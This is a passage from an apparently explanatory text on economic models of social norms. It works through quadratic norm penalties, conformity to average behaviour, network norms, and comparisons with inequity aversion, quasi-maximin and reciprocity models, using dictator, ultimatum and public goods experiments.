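We can infer little about the penalty's shape from average behaviour. If the average gift is 25 dollars, everyone may be giving 25, as a quadratic penalty with one common β would imply, or half the dictators may be giving 50 and the rest nothing. Kessler and Leider make the same point about their handshake agreements, which could raise the average because many people do a little more or because a few switch to full compliance. A modeller who fits one β to the average would get the same β in both cases. But a small rise in β would move everyone a little in the first case and only the few people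 close to switching in the second.

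## What if the norm is simply what other people do?

The Colombian fishing communities took more when they expected others to take more. A fixed norm could not explain this, but a descriptive norm, which changes with what people do, might. The simplest version replaces m with the group's average action, x̄.

Suppose that each person has a private ideal point t, like the amateur musician, and the utility

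U = −½(x − t)² − (β/2)(x − x̄)²

In a group too large for anyone to shift the average alone, each person's best choice is

x = (t + βx̄)/(1 + β)

Averaging both sides over the group gives x̄ = (t̄ + βx̄)/(1 + β), where t̄ is the average ideal point. This holds only if x̄ = t̄, so the average action equals the average ideal point at every β. Substituting back gives

x − t̄ = (t − t̄)/(1 + β)

The spread shrinks by a factor of 1 + β, as it did with a fixed norm, but β no longer affects the centre.

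Suppose the ideal points are 20, 40 and 90, with equal numbers of people at each. Their average is 50. When β is 1, people choose 35, 45 and 70, and the average is still 50. With a fixed norm of 30 they would choose 25, 35 and 60, and the average would fall to 40. (In a group of only three people, each can shift the average a little. Players who take this into account choose 32, 44 and 74, which again average 50.)

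A campaign that misleads people about the average can change their behaviour for a while. If everyone believes the average is 30, they choose 25, 35 and 60, as they would with a fixed norm of 30. If they then see that the average was 40, they choose 30, 40 and 65, which average 45. Each further round halves the remaining gap to 50. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) shows that repeated averaging of this kind leads to the game's only Nash equilibrium.

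### When everyone faces the same temptation

Now suppose that everyone simply wants more, as a dictator does:

U = x − (β/2)(x − x̄)²

The best choice is x = x̄ + 1/β. Everyone is tempted to exceed the average by 1/β, which they cannot all do, so conformity alone does not restrain them and the group keeps going up until it reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and everyone starts at 50. When β is 0.04, they all move to 75 and then to 100. When β is 1, they go up by 1 at a time and take fifty steps to reach 100. At the limit, nobody departs from the average, so nobody incurs a penalty. A fixed norm of 50 with a β of 0.04 would have held them at 75.

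In the public goods game, players are tempted to give less than others do, so contributions fall to zero. With a return of 0.4 per token and a β of 0.3, each player wants to give 2 tokens less than the average. If players go by the previous round's average, contributions fall from 10 tokens to zero in five rounds. Contributions in real experiments usually decline too, though conformity is only one possible reason.

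People with a fixed norm can limit how much the others take. Suppose β is 0.1 and half of the group always takes 50. The conformists then settle at 70, which is 10 above the overall average of 60. If only a fifth of the group always takes 50, the conformists end up taking 100.

This is a problem for the conformity explanation of the Colombian results. In that game selfish players take 6 units each, and if everyone takes 6, nobody departs from the average. So 6 remains an equilibrium however much people want to conform. Conformity can explain why participants took only 4.6 units, but only because they expected the others to take about 3.9 each. With the payoffs in that experiment, a weight of about 42 on the others' average makes 4.6 the best response to this expectation. That weight also implies a slope of about 0.16, not far above the 0.10 to 0.12 that Velez and colleagues estimated. But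 the others took about 4.6, and players who learned this would take more, until the group drifted up to 6, so lasting restraint would need some other motive as well.

### What does a moving norm do to money incentives?

Fischer and Huddart, in *Optimal Contracting with Endogenous Social Norms*, study a firm where each worker's norm for effort is (1 − α)A + αS. Here A is a personal norm, S is the average effort of colleagues, and α is below 1. The cost of effort depends on how far the worker goes beyond this norm.

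Suppose, for illustration, that this cost is half the square of the excess and that the firm pays a bonus for each unit of effort. Each worker then exceeds the norm by the amount of the bonus, and identical workers choose

effort = A + bonus/(1 − α)

With a personal norm of 10 and a bonus of 2, effort is 12 if α is zero, 14 if it is 0.5 and 20 if it is 0.8. Raising the bonus by 1 raises effort by 1, 2 and 5 respectively. The bonus makes everyone work harder, which raises the norm and so raises effort further. As α approaches 1, the personal norm restrains effort less and less, and the multiplier grows without limit.

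The same mechanism can spoil the incentive if workers can improve their measured performance by manipulating the figures. Fischer and Huddart assume that workers feel less inhibited about manipulation when their colleagues do more of it. If μ is the weight on colleagues' manipulation, their equations imply that each extra unit of effort from a higher bonus comes with (1 − α)/(1 − μ) extra units of manipulation. That is one unit if α and μ are equal, but five if α is 0.5 and μ is 0.9. Effort still rises with the bonus, but hardly at all when μ is close to 1, because inflated figures leave less for honest effort to add.

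A firm may therefore want to keep some workers apart. Fischer and Huddart discuss accounting firms that sell both audits and consulting. If consultants have stronger incentives to please clients, their behaviour can weaken the auditors' norm against doing so, and a failed audit usually costs the firm more than a failed consulting project. Splitting the firm protects the auditors' norm but loses the business that each side brings the other.

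Hiring is harder to fix. A firm that offers strong incentives wants workers who respond strongly to their colleagues' effort but weakly to their colleagues' manipulation. Its contract attracts workers who can raise measured performance most easily. That helps the firm select on effort, but it also attracts those who most readily join in manipulation, and no contract in the model can keep them out.

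All of this is theory, but the paper cites Fisman and Miguel's study of unpaid parking tickets among diplomats in New York as evidence that norms matter. The study found that diplomats behaved like people in their home countries. This suggests that norms persist, but also that the average that sets a person's norm need not be that of the people nearby.

### Whose average?

*Social Norms in Networks* (Ushchev and Zenou, 2019) defines each person's norm as the average action of their neighbours in a network. The utility function is otherwise the same as the musician's. In the table, three people have ideal points of 20, 40 and 90, and β is 1. The first row differs slightly from the earlier example because nobody counts as their own neighbour.

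| Links | Ideal 20 | Ideal 40 | Ideal 90 | Average | All three, as β grows very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everyone | 38 | 46 | 66 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the 20 knows both others | 35 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 45 | 42.5 |
| Only the 90 knows both others | 45 | 55 | 70 | 56.7 | 60 |

The average now depends on β, because the person in the middle influences two people and the others influence only one. With a very large β, everyone's action is close to the average of the ideal points, weighted by each person's number of links. If everyone has the same number of links, β has no effect on the average, as before.

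As the weight rises, one person's choice can also fall and then rise. In the second row, the person with an ideal of 40 chooses 37.5 when β is 1, because their only neighbour wants 20. But that neighbour also conforms to the person who wants 90, and does so more as β rises. When β is 4, the person with an ideal of 40 chooses 40 again, and at higher weights they choose more than 40.

Differences persist more when like-minded people are neighbours. Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021), in *Discord and Harmony in Networks*, analyse a ring of people divided into two camps. Those at the boundary end up close to the midpoint between the camps, while those deep inside a camp stay nearer their ideal. Suppose a ring has four people, two who want 0 and two who want 100, and β is 1. They choose 25 and 75 if like-minded people sit side by side, but 33 and 67 if the two types alternate.

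When everyone is tempted to take more, no network can moderate the temptation. Whoever takes least cannot be above their neighbours' average, so the norm gives them no reason to hold back and they want to take more. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) simulates people who copy their neighbours, taking account of how well a neighbour's action fits the local pattern. The norm is neutral here too, because the pressure to conform works the same way whether that pattern is cooperation or defection.

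### Does only the average matter?

With a quadratic penalty, the spread of other people's actions has no effect on the best choice. Suppose a player will meet a random partner and dislikes differing from them. The expected squared difference is

(x − average)² + variance

and the player can do nothing about the variance. Half the population giving everything and half giving nothing should therefore have the same effect as everyone giving half.

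Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,203 people in the United States in *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose and Polarized Norms*. Pairs played a public goods game in which each player could contribute up to 4 tokens, and the pair's total was multiplied by 1.4 and shared equally. Participants saw the distribution from which their partner's contribution would come. Its average was 1.6 or 2.4 tokens, and the contributions were either close together (tight), spread out (loose) or mostly at the two extremes (polarised).

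People's own contributions followed the same patterns, with a variance of 1.26 in the tight condition, 1.65 in the loose one and 2.68 in the polarised one. Each person saw a randomly assigned distribution, so this is strong evidence against a quadratic penalty around the average with the same β in every condition.

Dimant and colleagues explain the pattern with a penalty proportional to the difference between what a player gives and what their partner gives. Suppose the partner gives 4 tokens with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise gives nothing. The player loses 2 units of utility for each token they give below the partner's amount, and 0.5 for each token above it. Giving one more token reduces the expected penalty for giving too little by 0.8, raises the expected penalty for giving too much by 0.3, and costs the player 0.3 in earnings. The player gains 0.2 from each token up to 4, so they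 give 4. If the penalty for giving too little were only 1 per token, the player would give nothing. Neither player chooses an amount in between, although giving 2 would keep them within 2 tokens of their partner in either case. In the polarised condition with the lower average, 46 percent of people gave more than 2.

However, people can also see a polarised distribution as two norms, one for contributors and one for free-riders. Those who choose one of these as their m would give extreme amounts even with a quadratic penalty. The experiment by d'Adda and colleagues, in which scattered opinions led to scattered gifts, is ambiguous in the same way.

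Personal values also mattered more when others' behaviour was less uniform. Before seeing the distribution, participants said how much they thought one should contribute. In the team's statistical model, each extra token in that answer was associated with an extra contribution of 0.52 tokens in the tight condition, 0.81 in the loose one and 0.89 in the polarised one. This pattern would appear if people were less drawn to others' behaviour when it varied more, but the proportional penalty would also produce it.

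### Can a norm last if it doesn't suit most people?

An average may also describe a norm poorly. If half the population chooses 0 and half chooses 1, nobody chooses 0.5. In *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms*, Michaeli and Spiro (2017) therefore define a norm as an action that many people choose exactly, despite having different private opinions. The norm is biased if it differs from the average private opinion. In their model, each person feels pressure from every other person separately, and the pressure grows with the distance between their actions.

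If this pressure is quadratic or otherwise convex, no norm can exist, because people move closer together but never choose the same action. Similarly, nobody complied exactly with a fixed norm under a quadratic penalty. A norm can exist only if the pressure is concave or proportional and its weight is large enough. Who follows the norm then depends on whether the pressure or the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion is more concave.

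The table shows both cases, with private opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1. In the "alienating" society, any difference from another person brings the full pressure of 1.2, and discomfort is proportional to the distance from one's own opinion. In the "inverting" society, any departure from one's own opinion causes a discomfort of 1, whatever its size, and pressure is 8/3 times the distance from the other person.

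| Location of the norm | Followers, alienating society | Followers, inverting society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 | No norm possible | 75% |

People in the alienating society follow the norm if it is close enough to their own opinion. Everyone whose opinion is below −0.25 abandons a norm at 0.5, which makes it easier for others to abandon it too. In the inverting society, as under a fixed norm, mild critics speak freely and strong ones conform, so more people support a norm at the edge.

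If private opinions gradually moved away from an old norm, the alienating society would follow it less and less, and might abandon it, while the inverting society would follow it more. Michaeli and Spiro suggest that this could help explain why some norms survive in religious communities and honour cultures, but they do not test whether these communities resemble the inverting society. For the resemblance to hold, people in these communities would have to mind small pretences almost as much as large ones, and the norm's mildest critics would have to be the most outspoken.

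### When the norm and the weight both evolve

So far people have conformed to what others do, but they can also conform only in what they say. Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms*, give separate weights to norms in general and to conformity in particular. Two players must clear a snowdrift at a total cost of c, and each gains b if it is cleared. Each decides whether to help and also says whether helping is right. A player's utility is

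(1 − ψ) × material payoff + ψ × norm utility

Norm utility gives weight 1 − τ to coherence, meaning that players do what they say is right, and weight τ to conformity, meaning that what they say matches what others say or do.

Suppose b is 1.5 and c is 1. Selfish players help half of the time in equilibrium. If everyone says that helping is right, the model's solution becomes

rate of helping = 0.5 + (1 − τ)ψ/(1 − ψ)

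up to a maximum of 1. When ψ is 0.2, players help 75 percent of the time if they care only about coherence, 60 percent if τ is 0.6, and 50 percent if they care only about conformity. With a τ of 1, even a very large ψ has no effect on what they do, because they can satisfy the norm just by agreeing with each other. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone says that helping is wrong. The second term then becomes negative, and a heavier weight on coherence makes people help less.

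Zimmaro and colleagues then let players copy the behaviour, stated beliefs and weights of others with higher utility. With the same payoffs, simulated populations of 100 often split into two groups. About two thirds of players had a ψ close to 1 and a τ close to zero, and they almost always helped. About a third had a ψ close to zero and almost never helped, so an average ψ for the whole population would describe neither group.

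The team use "cultural tightness" for the degree to which people share a belief and act on it. In their simulations, tightness fell as the benefit of clearing the snowdrift, b, grew. When everyone helped at the start, a larger benefit even led people to help less. This fits the idea that hardship produces stricter cultures, but it depends partly on how the model measures utility. Norm utility can never exceed 1, however large b is. When b is small, players who care only about coherence do well by comparison and others copy them. When b is large, players who care about material payoffs often do better. The direction in which ψ evolves therefore depends on how many units of material payoff are treated as equal to one unit of norm utility, which the team assumed and nobody has measured.

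## How do the predictions differ from inequity aversion and other social preferences?

The utility functions above penalise distance from a norm. Economists have also modelled unselfish behaviour without a norm, by assuming that people care about what others earn or how kindly others treat them. In a dictator game, some of these models predict much the same gifts as the norm-penalty formula. The predictions differ when the other player can refuse, when group members pay for something they share, or when a gift would leave the giver worse off than the recipient.

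### The rival formulas

The best-known rival is inequity aversion, which Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, define for two players as

U = π − α × max(π′ − π, 0) − λ × max(π − π′, 0)

where π′ is the other player's payoff. The envy weight α applies when the player earns less than the other, and the guilt weight λ applies when the player earns more. (Fehr and Schmidt call the guilt weight β.) They assume that λ is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone with a λ of ½ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to a poorer player. Someone with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to take 1.25 dollars away from a richer one. In larger groups, players average each kind of gap over all the others.

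In the model by Bolton and Ockenfels, people compare their own payoff with the total instead:

U = f(π, σ)

Here σ is the player's share of the total. With n players, the ideal share is 1/n, and σ is also set to 1/n if everyone gets nothing. With two players this model is close to inequity aversion, but with three their predictions can differ. A player who earns the average, while one of the others earns more and the other earns less, has the ideal share in this model, but in Fehr and Schmidt's model both gaps lower that player's utility.

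Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), leave envy out:

U = (1 − w)π + w[δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

The weight w measures concern for the group, and δ divides that concern between the worst-off player and the total. Economists call these preferences quasi-maximin, because a pure maximin rule would look only at the lowest payoff. Simple altruism is simpler still:

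U = π + aπ′

with a between 0 and 1. There is also a curved version, in which an extra dollar counts for less the more its recipient already has.

Reciprocity is harder to model because people judge whether an action is kind by what they believe the other player intended. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) starts from the observations that people make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, and that they do less of both when the sacrifice is larger.

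In Rabin's example, two people would rather go out together than separately, but one prefers opera and the other boxing. Suppose the opera lover expects the boxing fan to go to the boxing. If the opera lover thinks the boxing fan expects company there, the choice looks harmless, and the opera lover goes too. But if the opera lover thinks the boxing fan expects them to be at the opera, the boxing fan seems to be giving up company just to spoil the opera lover's evening. The opera lover may then retaliate by going to the opera alone.

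The best response to the same action therefore changes with beliefs, even though the payoffs do not. Rabin points out that no utility function that depends only on actions can reproduce this. So none of the formulas above can reproduce it, and neither can a norm penalty with a fixed m.

### An equal split as the norm

Bolton and Ockenfels illustrate their two-player model with a quadratic example,

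U = aπ − (b/2)(σ − ½)²

which is the norm-penalty utility with x as the player's share and m as one half. The only difference is one of scale. The payoff is in money and the penalty is in shares, so for a sum X the best share to keep is ½ + aX/b. A dictator who keeps 75 percent of 100 dollars would keep 60 percent of 40 dollars and all of 200. This is the reverse of the problem with a constant β in money, which made people more generous as the sum grew. The small decline in giving that Larney and colleagues found lies between the two, much closer to a constant share.

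The example extends to other values of m. Under a libertarian norm, for instance, a student who produced 800 of 1,000 kroner can keep all 800 without guilt, whereas under inequity aversion guilt begins at 500.

Fehr and Schmidt's model shares this flexibility with the quadratic formula. They say that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, and they choose equality as the reference because participants in a laboratory arrive as equals and get their roles at random. A modeller could use deserved payoffs instead. The more important differences between the models are the shape of the penalty and whether it applies to payoffs or to actions.

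### Dictator games: all or nothing?

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator who gives away a dollar narrows the payoff gap by two dollars. This raises the dictator's utility if 2λ is above 1, until the payoffs are equal, so the dictator gives half if λ is above ½ and nothing if it is below. Quasi-maximin preferences also predict a gift of half or nothing, with the switch at w(1 + δ) = 1. A simple altruist gives nothing, because they value a dollar of their own more than a dollar of the recipient's.

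The quadratic penalty predicts gifts between nothing and half, and some dictators in experiments do give such amounts. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20 percent gave nothing, 60 percent gave something less than half and 20 percent gave half. In another, the figures were roughly 40, 20 and 40 percent. Fehr and Schmidt say that the data clearly refute the prediction of their linear model, and they suggest making guilt grow faster than the payoff gap.

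If guilt is (κ/2) times the square of the gap, the repaired model is identical to the norm-penalty formula with β = 4κ, because the gap is twice the amount by which the dictator exceeds an equal split. Data from dictator games alone therefore cannot distinguish a norm of equal sharing from a quadratic dislike of being ahead.

### Ultimatum games: why refuse money?

Suppose a responder's norm is about their own actions, such as "share fairly when you are the one dividing". Accepting a bad offer doesn't breach it, so the responder has no reason to refuse. Proposers who know this can behave like dictators. Such a norm can explain why people give in dictator games, but not why they offer more in ultimatum games. A modeller would have to add a second norm, for example that people should turn down insulting offers.

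A norm about shares can explain why responders refuse offers only if refusing does not count as a departure from the norm. If the norm is half of the money originally on the table, a responder who refuses gets nothing and so falls as far below the norm as possible. If the norm is half of what the two players receive, refusing leaves both with nothing, and neither has an unfair share. Bolton and Ockenfels ensure this by defining each player's share as 1/n, an equal share, when the total is zero.

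Let s be the share offered, with the whole sum equal to 1. Under the second reading, accepting yields

γs − (β/2)(s − ½)²

and refusing yields zero. When β/γ is 8, the responder accepts if s is at least 4(s − ½)², which simplifies to

4s² − 5s + 1 ≤ 0

With this norm penalty, the responder refuses any offer below 25 percent. In Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion model, accepting a share s below half yields s − α(1 − 2s), where α is the weight on envy, so the responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This cut-off is also 25 percent when α is 0.5.

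The two models agree at this cut-off but differ elsewhere. The quadratic penalty is two-sided, so a strict enough responder also rejects offers that are too generous. When β/γ is 24, the responder rejects offers below a third and above three quarters. A responder who insists on at least four ninths rejects anything above 56 percent. An inequity-averse responder accepts every offer above half, because λ is below 1. This prediction is much more plausible, except perhaps in places like the Au and Gnau villages, where people did reject large offers.

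The quadratic formula also uses the same weight to predict which offers a person refuses as a responder and how much they give as a dictator. The responder with a β/γ of 8 would, as a dictator, keep 62.5 percent and give 37.5 percent. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the same responder might give nothing, because the model has separate weights for envy, which determines refusals, and guilt, which determines gifts.

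Their calibration shows why the separation matters. To match behaviour in ultimatum games, they assume that 30 percent of people accept any offer, 30 percent require at least a quarter, 30 percent at least a third and 10 percent at least four ninths. If each person's cut-off came from a single weight on a quadratic penalty, the same people would give about 30 percent on average as dictators. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, put typical gifts at around 20 percent. To fit both games, a modeller probably needs a heavier weight on getting too little than on taking too much, or a separate motive for punishing proposers.

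#### When proposers compete

Fairness matters far less when several proposers bid for one responder. In an experiment by Roth and colleagues in four countries, nine proposers each offered a share, and the responder could accept or reject the highest. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this is the only equilibrium outcome, whatever the players' envy and guilt weights, because no proposer can prevent an unequal result and so each would rather win.

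A two-sided norm about one's own offer would restrain the bidding. Suppose the norm is to offer half, γ is 1 and β is 8. A proposer who wins with an offer of s gets (1 − s) − 4(s − ½)², which is negative once s is above three quarters, so offering half and losing would be better. Two such proposers would stop short of the competitive outcome. The experiment by Roth and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since two selfish bidders in a group of nine are enough to push the winning offer to the top. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a contest between just two people who have proved very inequity-averse in other games. This would also test for a norm about offers.

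### Public goods: one outcome or many?

With a fixed norm, each player's contribution to a linear public good depends only on their own weight, so there is a single equilibrium. Inequity aversion links the players, because what each one contributes affects who is ahead. Let r again be the return to each member from one token, and let k be the number of players for whom r + λ is below 1. Fehr and Schmidt show that these k players contribute nothing whatever the others do. For the rest there are two main cases:

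- If k/(n − 1) is above r/2, nobody contributes.
- If k/(n − 1) is below (r + λ − 1)/(α + λ) for every remaining player, there are also equilibria in which the remaining players all contribute the same amount, and this can be any amount up to everything they have.

Suppose four players each have 20 tokens, r is 0.4 and everyone's guilt weight is 0.8. If all contribute 10, a player who holds back one token gains 0.6 but loses 0.8 to guilt. A player who contributes one more token loses 0.6 and ends up with less than the others. No one gains by changing their contribution, and the same is true if everyone contributes 3 tokens or 20, so how much the group contributes depends on what its members expect of each other.

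If one of the four is selfish, k/(n − 1) is one third, which is above r/2 = 0.2, and all contributions fall to zero. Under a fixed norm, the other three would contribute as before.

Fehr and Schmidt collected results from the final rounds of repeated public goods experiments with 1,042 participants, 73 percent of whom contributed nothing. This fits their model well. In their calibration, only 40 percent of people feel enough guilt to contribute when r is 0.5, so more than 97 percent of groups of four would contain at least one free-rider. A fixed norm could also match the final rounds if most people put a weight on the penalty below the threshold, but then it could not explain why most people contribute when they play only once. Inequity aversion allows both outcomes, although Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how groups get from one to the other.

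The many equilibria depend on the kink in the guilt term. With quadratic guilt, holding back the first token causes almost no guilt, so the highest contributor always wants to give a little less, and contributions unravel to zero. A quadratic penalty on shares has the same effect. Curvature can therefore change the results qualitatively here, although Fehr and Schmidt write that it would not do so for their results in other games. To keep contributing when r is 0.4, a player must feel at least 0.6 of guilt for the first token of advantage. Someone who feels that much would give exactly half as a dictator. So the people who give intermediate amounts as dictators, whose behaviour the curvature was introduced to explain, cannot sustain equal contributions.

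#### Punishing free-riders

A norm about one's own contribution gives nobody a reason to pay to punish others, whereas envy gives a contributor who earns less than a free-rider a reason to narrow the gap. Fehr and Schmidt show that in a group of four, a single player with an envy weight of 1.5 and enough guilt can keep everyone contributing, if punishing costs less than a fifth of what it takes from the free-rider. Under their calibration, about 61 percent of groups would meet the conditions for full cooperation. In the experiment they set out to explain, by Fehr and Gächter, roughly 80 percent of participants contributed everything in the last round.

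#### Cooperating only with cooperators

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fixed penalty between 1 and 2 made players cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. Inequity aversion produces the opposite pattern if λ, the weight on being ahead, is above 0.4. A player facing a cooperator then cooperates, because cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives only 5 − 5λ. A player facing a defector always defects, because defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives −5α, where α is the weight on being behind.

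When people move one after the other, the evidence favours conditional cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt cite two studies in which second movers often cooperated after the first mover cooperated but almost never after a defection. A norm penalty can match this only if the norm depends on what the first mover did.

### Do people pay to make outcomes more equal?

Most of the games above cannot separate the models cleanly. As Charness and Rabin point out, a responder who rejects a low offer reduces inequality and punishes the proposer at the same time. They therefore designed 29 simple games, in which 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions for real money. In seven of the games, one person chose between two pairs of payoffs, so the chooser had nothing to retaliate for.

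In one choice, 36 people could either take 200 and leave 800 for another person, or leave both with nothing. These are the payoffs from accepting or refusing a 20 percent ultimatum offer, but here no proposer had made one. All 36 took the money. Fehr and Schmidt's calibration predicts that 70 percent would refuse it, and a model with an equal-share norm and a β/γ of 8 predicts that everyone with those preferences would. When another player had first passed up an equal split, 9 to 12 percent chose to leave both with nothing. That is still far less than the refusal rate in ordinary ultimatum games, so these participants may have been unusually reluctant to refuse money in general. But the fact that nobody refused without an unkind proposer is strong evidence that a dislike of unequal shares is not the main reason people refuse low offers.

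In another game, people chose between 400 for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other. About half chose the second option, giving up 25 to end up behind. Neither envy nor an equal-share norm can explain this. When the second option instead gave them 400 and the other player 750, equality cost them nothing, but only 31 percent chose it.

Across the seven games, quasi-maximin preferences were consistent with 97 percent of the choices, inequity aversion with 75 percent and self-interest with 68 percent. These figures overstate how well all three models predict, because a model is often consistent with either choice. When a model predicted only one choice, the prediction was correct 87 percent of the time for quasi-maximin, 64 percent for self-interest and 46 percent for inequity aversion.

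Charness and Rabin also estimated how much weight people put on the other player's payoff, relative to a total weight of 1 on both payoffs. The weight was about 0.42 when the person was ahead and close to zero when they were behind. A simple altruist would have the same weight in both positions, but a model with that restriction gave an estimate of 0.21 and fit the data much worse. Charness and Rabin stress that the estimates depend on the choice of games, and they do not claim to have disproved inequity aversion. Their data would be compatible with a minority of people being inequity-averse.

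Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, studied the same question in a dictator game where even the experimenters could not trace the dictators' choices. The dictator and the recipient each started with 10 dollars, and the experimenters tripled whatever the dictator gave, so any gift left the dictator with less than the recipient. Inequity aversion and an equal-share norm both predict no gifts, yet 19 of 30 dictators gave something, and the average gift was 3.60 dollars. Altruism could explain this, as could a norm about actions, such as helping when help is cheap.

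### Whose payoffs count?

In a group of three or more, someone who wants a fair share for themselves may choose differently from someone who cares how everyone fares. In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel asked students in Berlin to choose between three ways of dividing money among three people. The chooser was usually the middle earner and in most games received the same amount whatever they chose.

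In two games, the students could in effect tax the rich person to help the poor one. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that they will, because redistributing narrows the gaps between the chooser and each of the other two people. Bolton and Ockenfels' model predicts that they won't, because not redistributing brings the chooser's own share closer to one third. Redistributing gave the larger total payoff in one game and the smaller in the other. Of 136 choices, 60 percent fitted Fehr and Schmidt's prediction and 23 percent fitted Bolton and Ockenfels'. A quadratic penalty on one's own share, with a norm of one third, makes the same prediction as Bolton and Ockenfels' model, so it also fitted only 23 percent of the choices.

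Another game turned the result against Fehr and Schmidt too. The chooser always received 8 marks:

| Rich person | Chooser | Poor person | Model that predicts this choice | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 5 | Quasi-maximin | 21 of 30 |
| 13 | 8 | 3 | Equal share | 8 of 30 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | Inequity aversion | 1 of 30 |

Inequity aversion predicts the last row because it narrows the chooser's gap with the rich person by more than it widens the gap with the poor one, and envy has at least as much weight as guilt. But the last row makes both of the others poorer and helps nobody. When the experimenters changed the chooser's own payoffs to 7, 8 and 9 marks from top to bottom, 23 of 30 students still chose the first row, giving up 2 marks.

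Across all the games, Engelmann and Strobel found that the total payoff and the lowest payoff both influenced choices, and that Fehr and Schmidt's two gaps had no significant additional effect. When they left the lowest payoff out of the analysis, inequity aversion looked important. Inequity aversion therefore probably succeeded in the tax games because helping the poorest person also reduced inequality.

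Concern for the total and the lowest payoff also has limits. Cox and Sadiraj ran two further experiments in which a dictator always received 10 dollars and chose what three others would get.

| Experiment | First option | Second option | Third option | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total varies | 0, 6, 6 | 0, 15, 15 | 0, 2, 33 | Second (70%) |
| Lowest payoff varies | 0, 15, 15 | 3, 12, 15 | 4, 5, 21 | Second (88%) |

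Quasi-maximin preferences predict the third option in both experiments, but only 15 percent chose it in the first and 6 percent in the second. People seem to have disliked giving one person so much more than the others, although the formula depends only on the total and the minimum.

Cox and Sadiraj write that inequality-aversion models predict the first option when the total varies. That is true of Fehr and Schmidt's model but not of Bolton and Ockenfels'. The second option gives the dictator 10 dollars out of 40, which is the equal share for one of four people. An equal-share norm therefore predicts the most common choice, and Fehr and Schmidt's model does not. In the other experiment, the dictator's share is a quarter under every option, so the same norm makes no prediction, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's model correctly predicts the second option.

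Cox and Sadiraj propose a curved form of altruism that puts less weight on people who are ahead. It is consistent with 85 percent of choices in the first of these experiments and 88 percent in the second. They developed it after seeing these data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

#### Economics students and everyone else

In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2004), Fehr, Naef and Schmidt object that Engelmann and Strobel's participants were students of economics and business. Fehr and Charness report that people from other fields care substantially more about equality, relative to the total payoff, than economists do. They also review studies in which people were sorted into types by their choices between equal and unequal payoffs. In these studies, 7 to 12 percent of students were inequality-averse, compared with 23 to 68 percent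 of people in broad population samples.

This weakens any general conclusion that people care more about total payoffs than about equality. But it doesn't justify a model in which everyone is inequality-averse, since the broad samples also contain many people of other types.

### Does it matter how an outcome came about?

A model based only on outcomes predicts that a person's choice between two outcomes does not depend on what happened before. Charness and Rabin tested this by having participants choose between 400 for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player. About half took the 375 when the other player had done nothing. When the other player had passed up 550 each to force this choice, the proportion fell to 7 percent in Barcelona and 18 percent in Berkeley.

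People stopped helping players who had behaved selfishly but did not reward kindness. When the other player had given up a large payoff to let them choose, 38 or 39 percent made the sacrifice, slightly fewer than when the other player had made no prior move. A conditional norm, which stops applying once the other player breaks it, would predict this asymmetry better than a simple wish to repay kindness.

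In a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, which Fehr and Charness describe, the estimated weights also vary with the kind of game. Across 41 articles, the average envy weight was 0.27 in dictator games but 0.73 in games where both players make choices, while the guilt weight fell from 0.39 to 0.21. If these weights measured only a taste for certain outcomes, they should be about the same in both kinds of game. The envy weight probably includes some anger at opponents, so a modeller shouldn't use an estimate from ultimatum games to predict how people vote on taxes.

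The available options affect behaviour even when nobody else has acted. Cox and Sadiraj repeated their tripled-gift experiment but also let dictators take up to 5 dollars from the other person. In this version, 69 percent took money and only 9 percent gave any, compared with 63 percent who gave in the original. The new option may have changed what people considered fair, so that not taking money became decent behaviour. But Cox and Sadiraj show that fixed preferences can also produce this result, if a person prefers giving to doing nothing and taking to giving. An experimenter would have to measure the norm separately to decide between these explanations.

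### What each model can produce

The table uses the basic version of each model. The norm penalty is quadratic with a fixed norm, and the other models are linear. "Equal share" applies the norm penalty to a player's share of the total payoff, as in Bolton and Ockenfels' quadratic example.

| Model | Dictator gifts between nothing and half | Refusal of low ultimatum offers | Contributions to a linear public good | Gifts that put the giver behind | Different responses to the same payoffs, depending on intentions |
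|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm about own action | Yes | No | Yes, one outcome | Yes, if the norm asks for them | No |
| Equal share | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inequity aversion | No, nothing or half | Yes | Yes, many outcomes, if few players are selfish | No | No |
| Quasi-maximin | No, nothing or half | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple altruism | No, nothing | No | Yes, all or nothing | Yes, if the gift is multiplied enough | No |
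| Reciprocity | No, since the recipient has done nothing kind | Yes | Yes, with two players who expect kindness | Only in return for kindness | Yes |

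## Can what people think fair be told apart from how much they care?

A dictator who gives little may care little about fairness, or may sincerely think the other person deserves little. In the norm-penalty formula, the first dictator has a low weight on the norm, and the second has a norm that favours the dictator. Both can give the same amount, so an observer who sees only one gift cannot tell which kind of dictator gave it.

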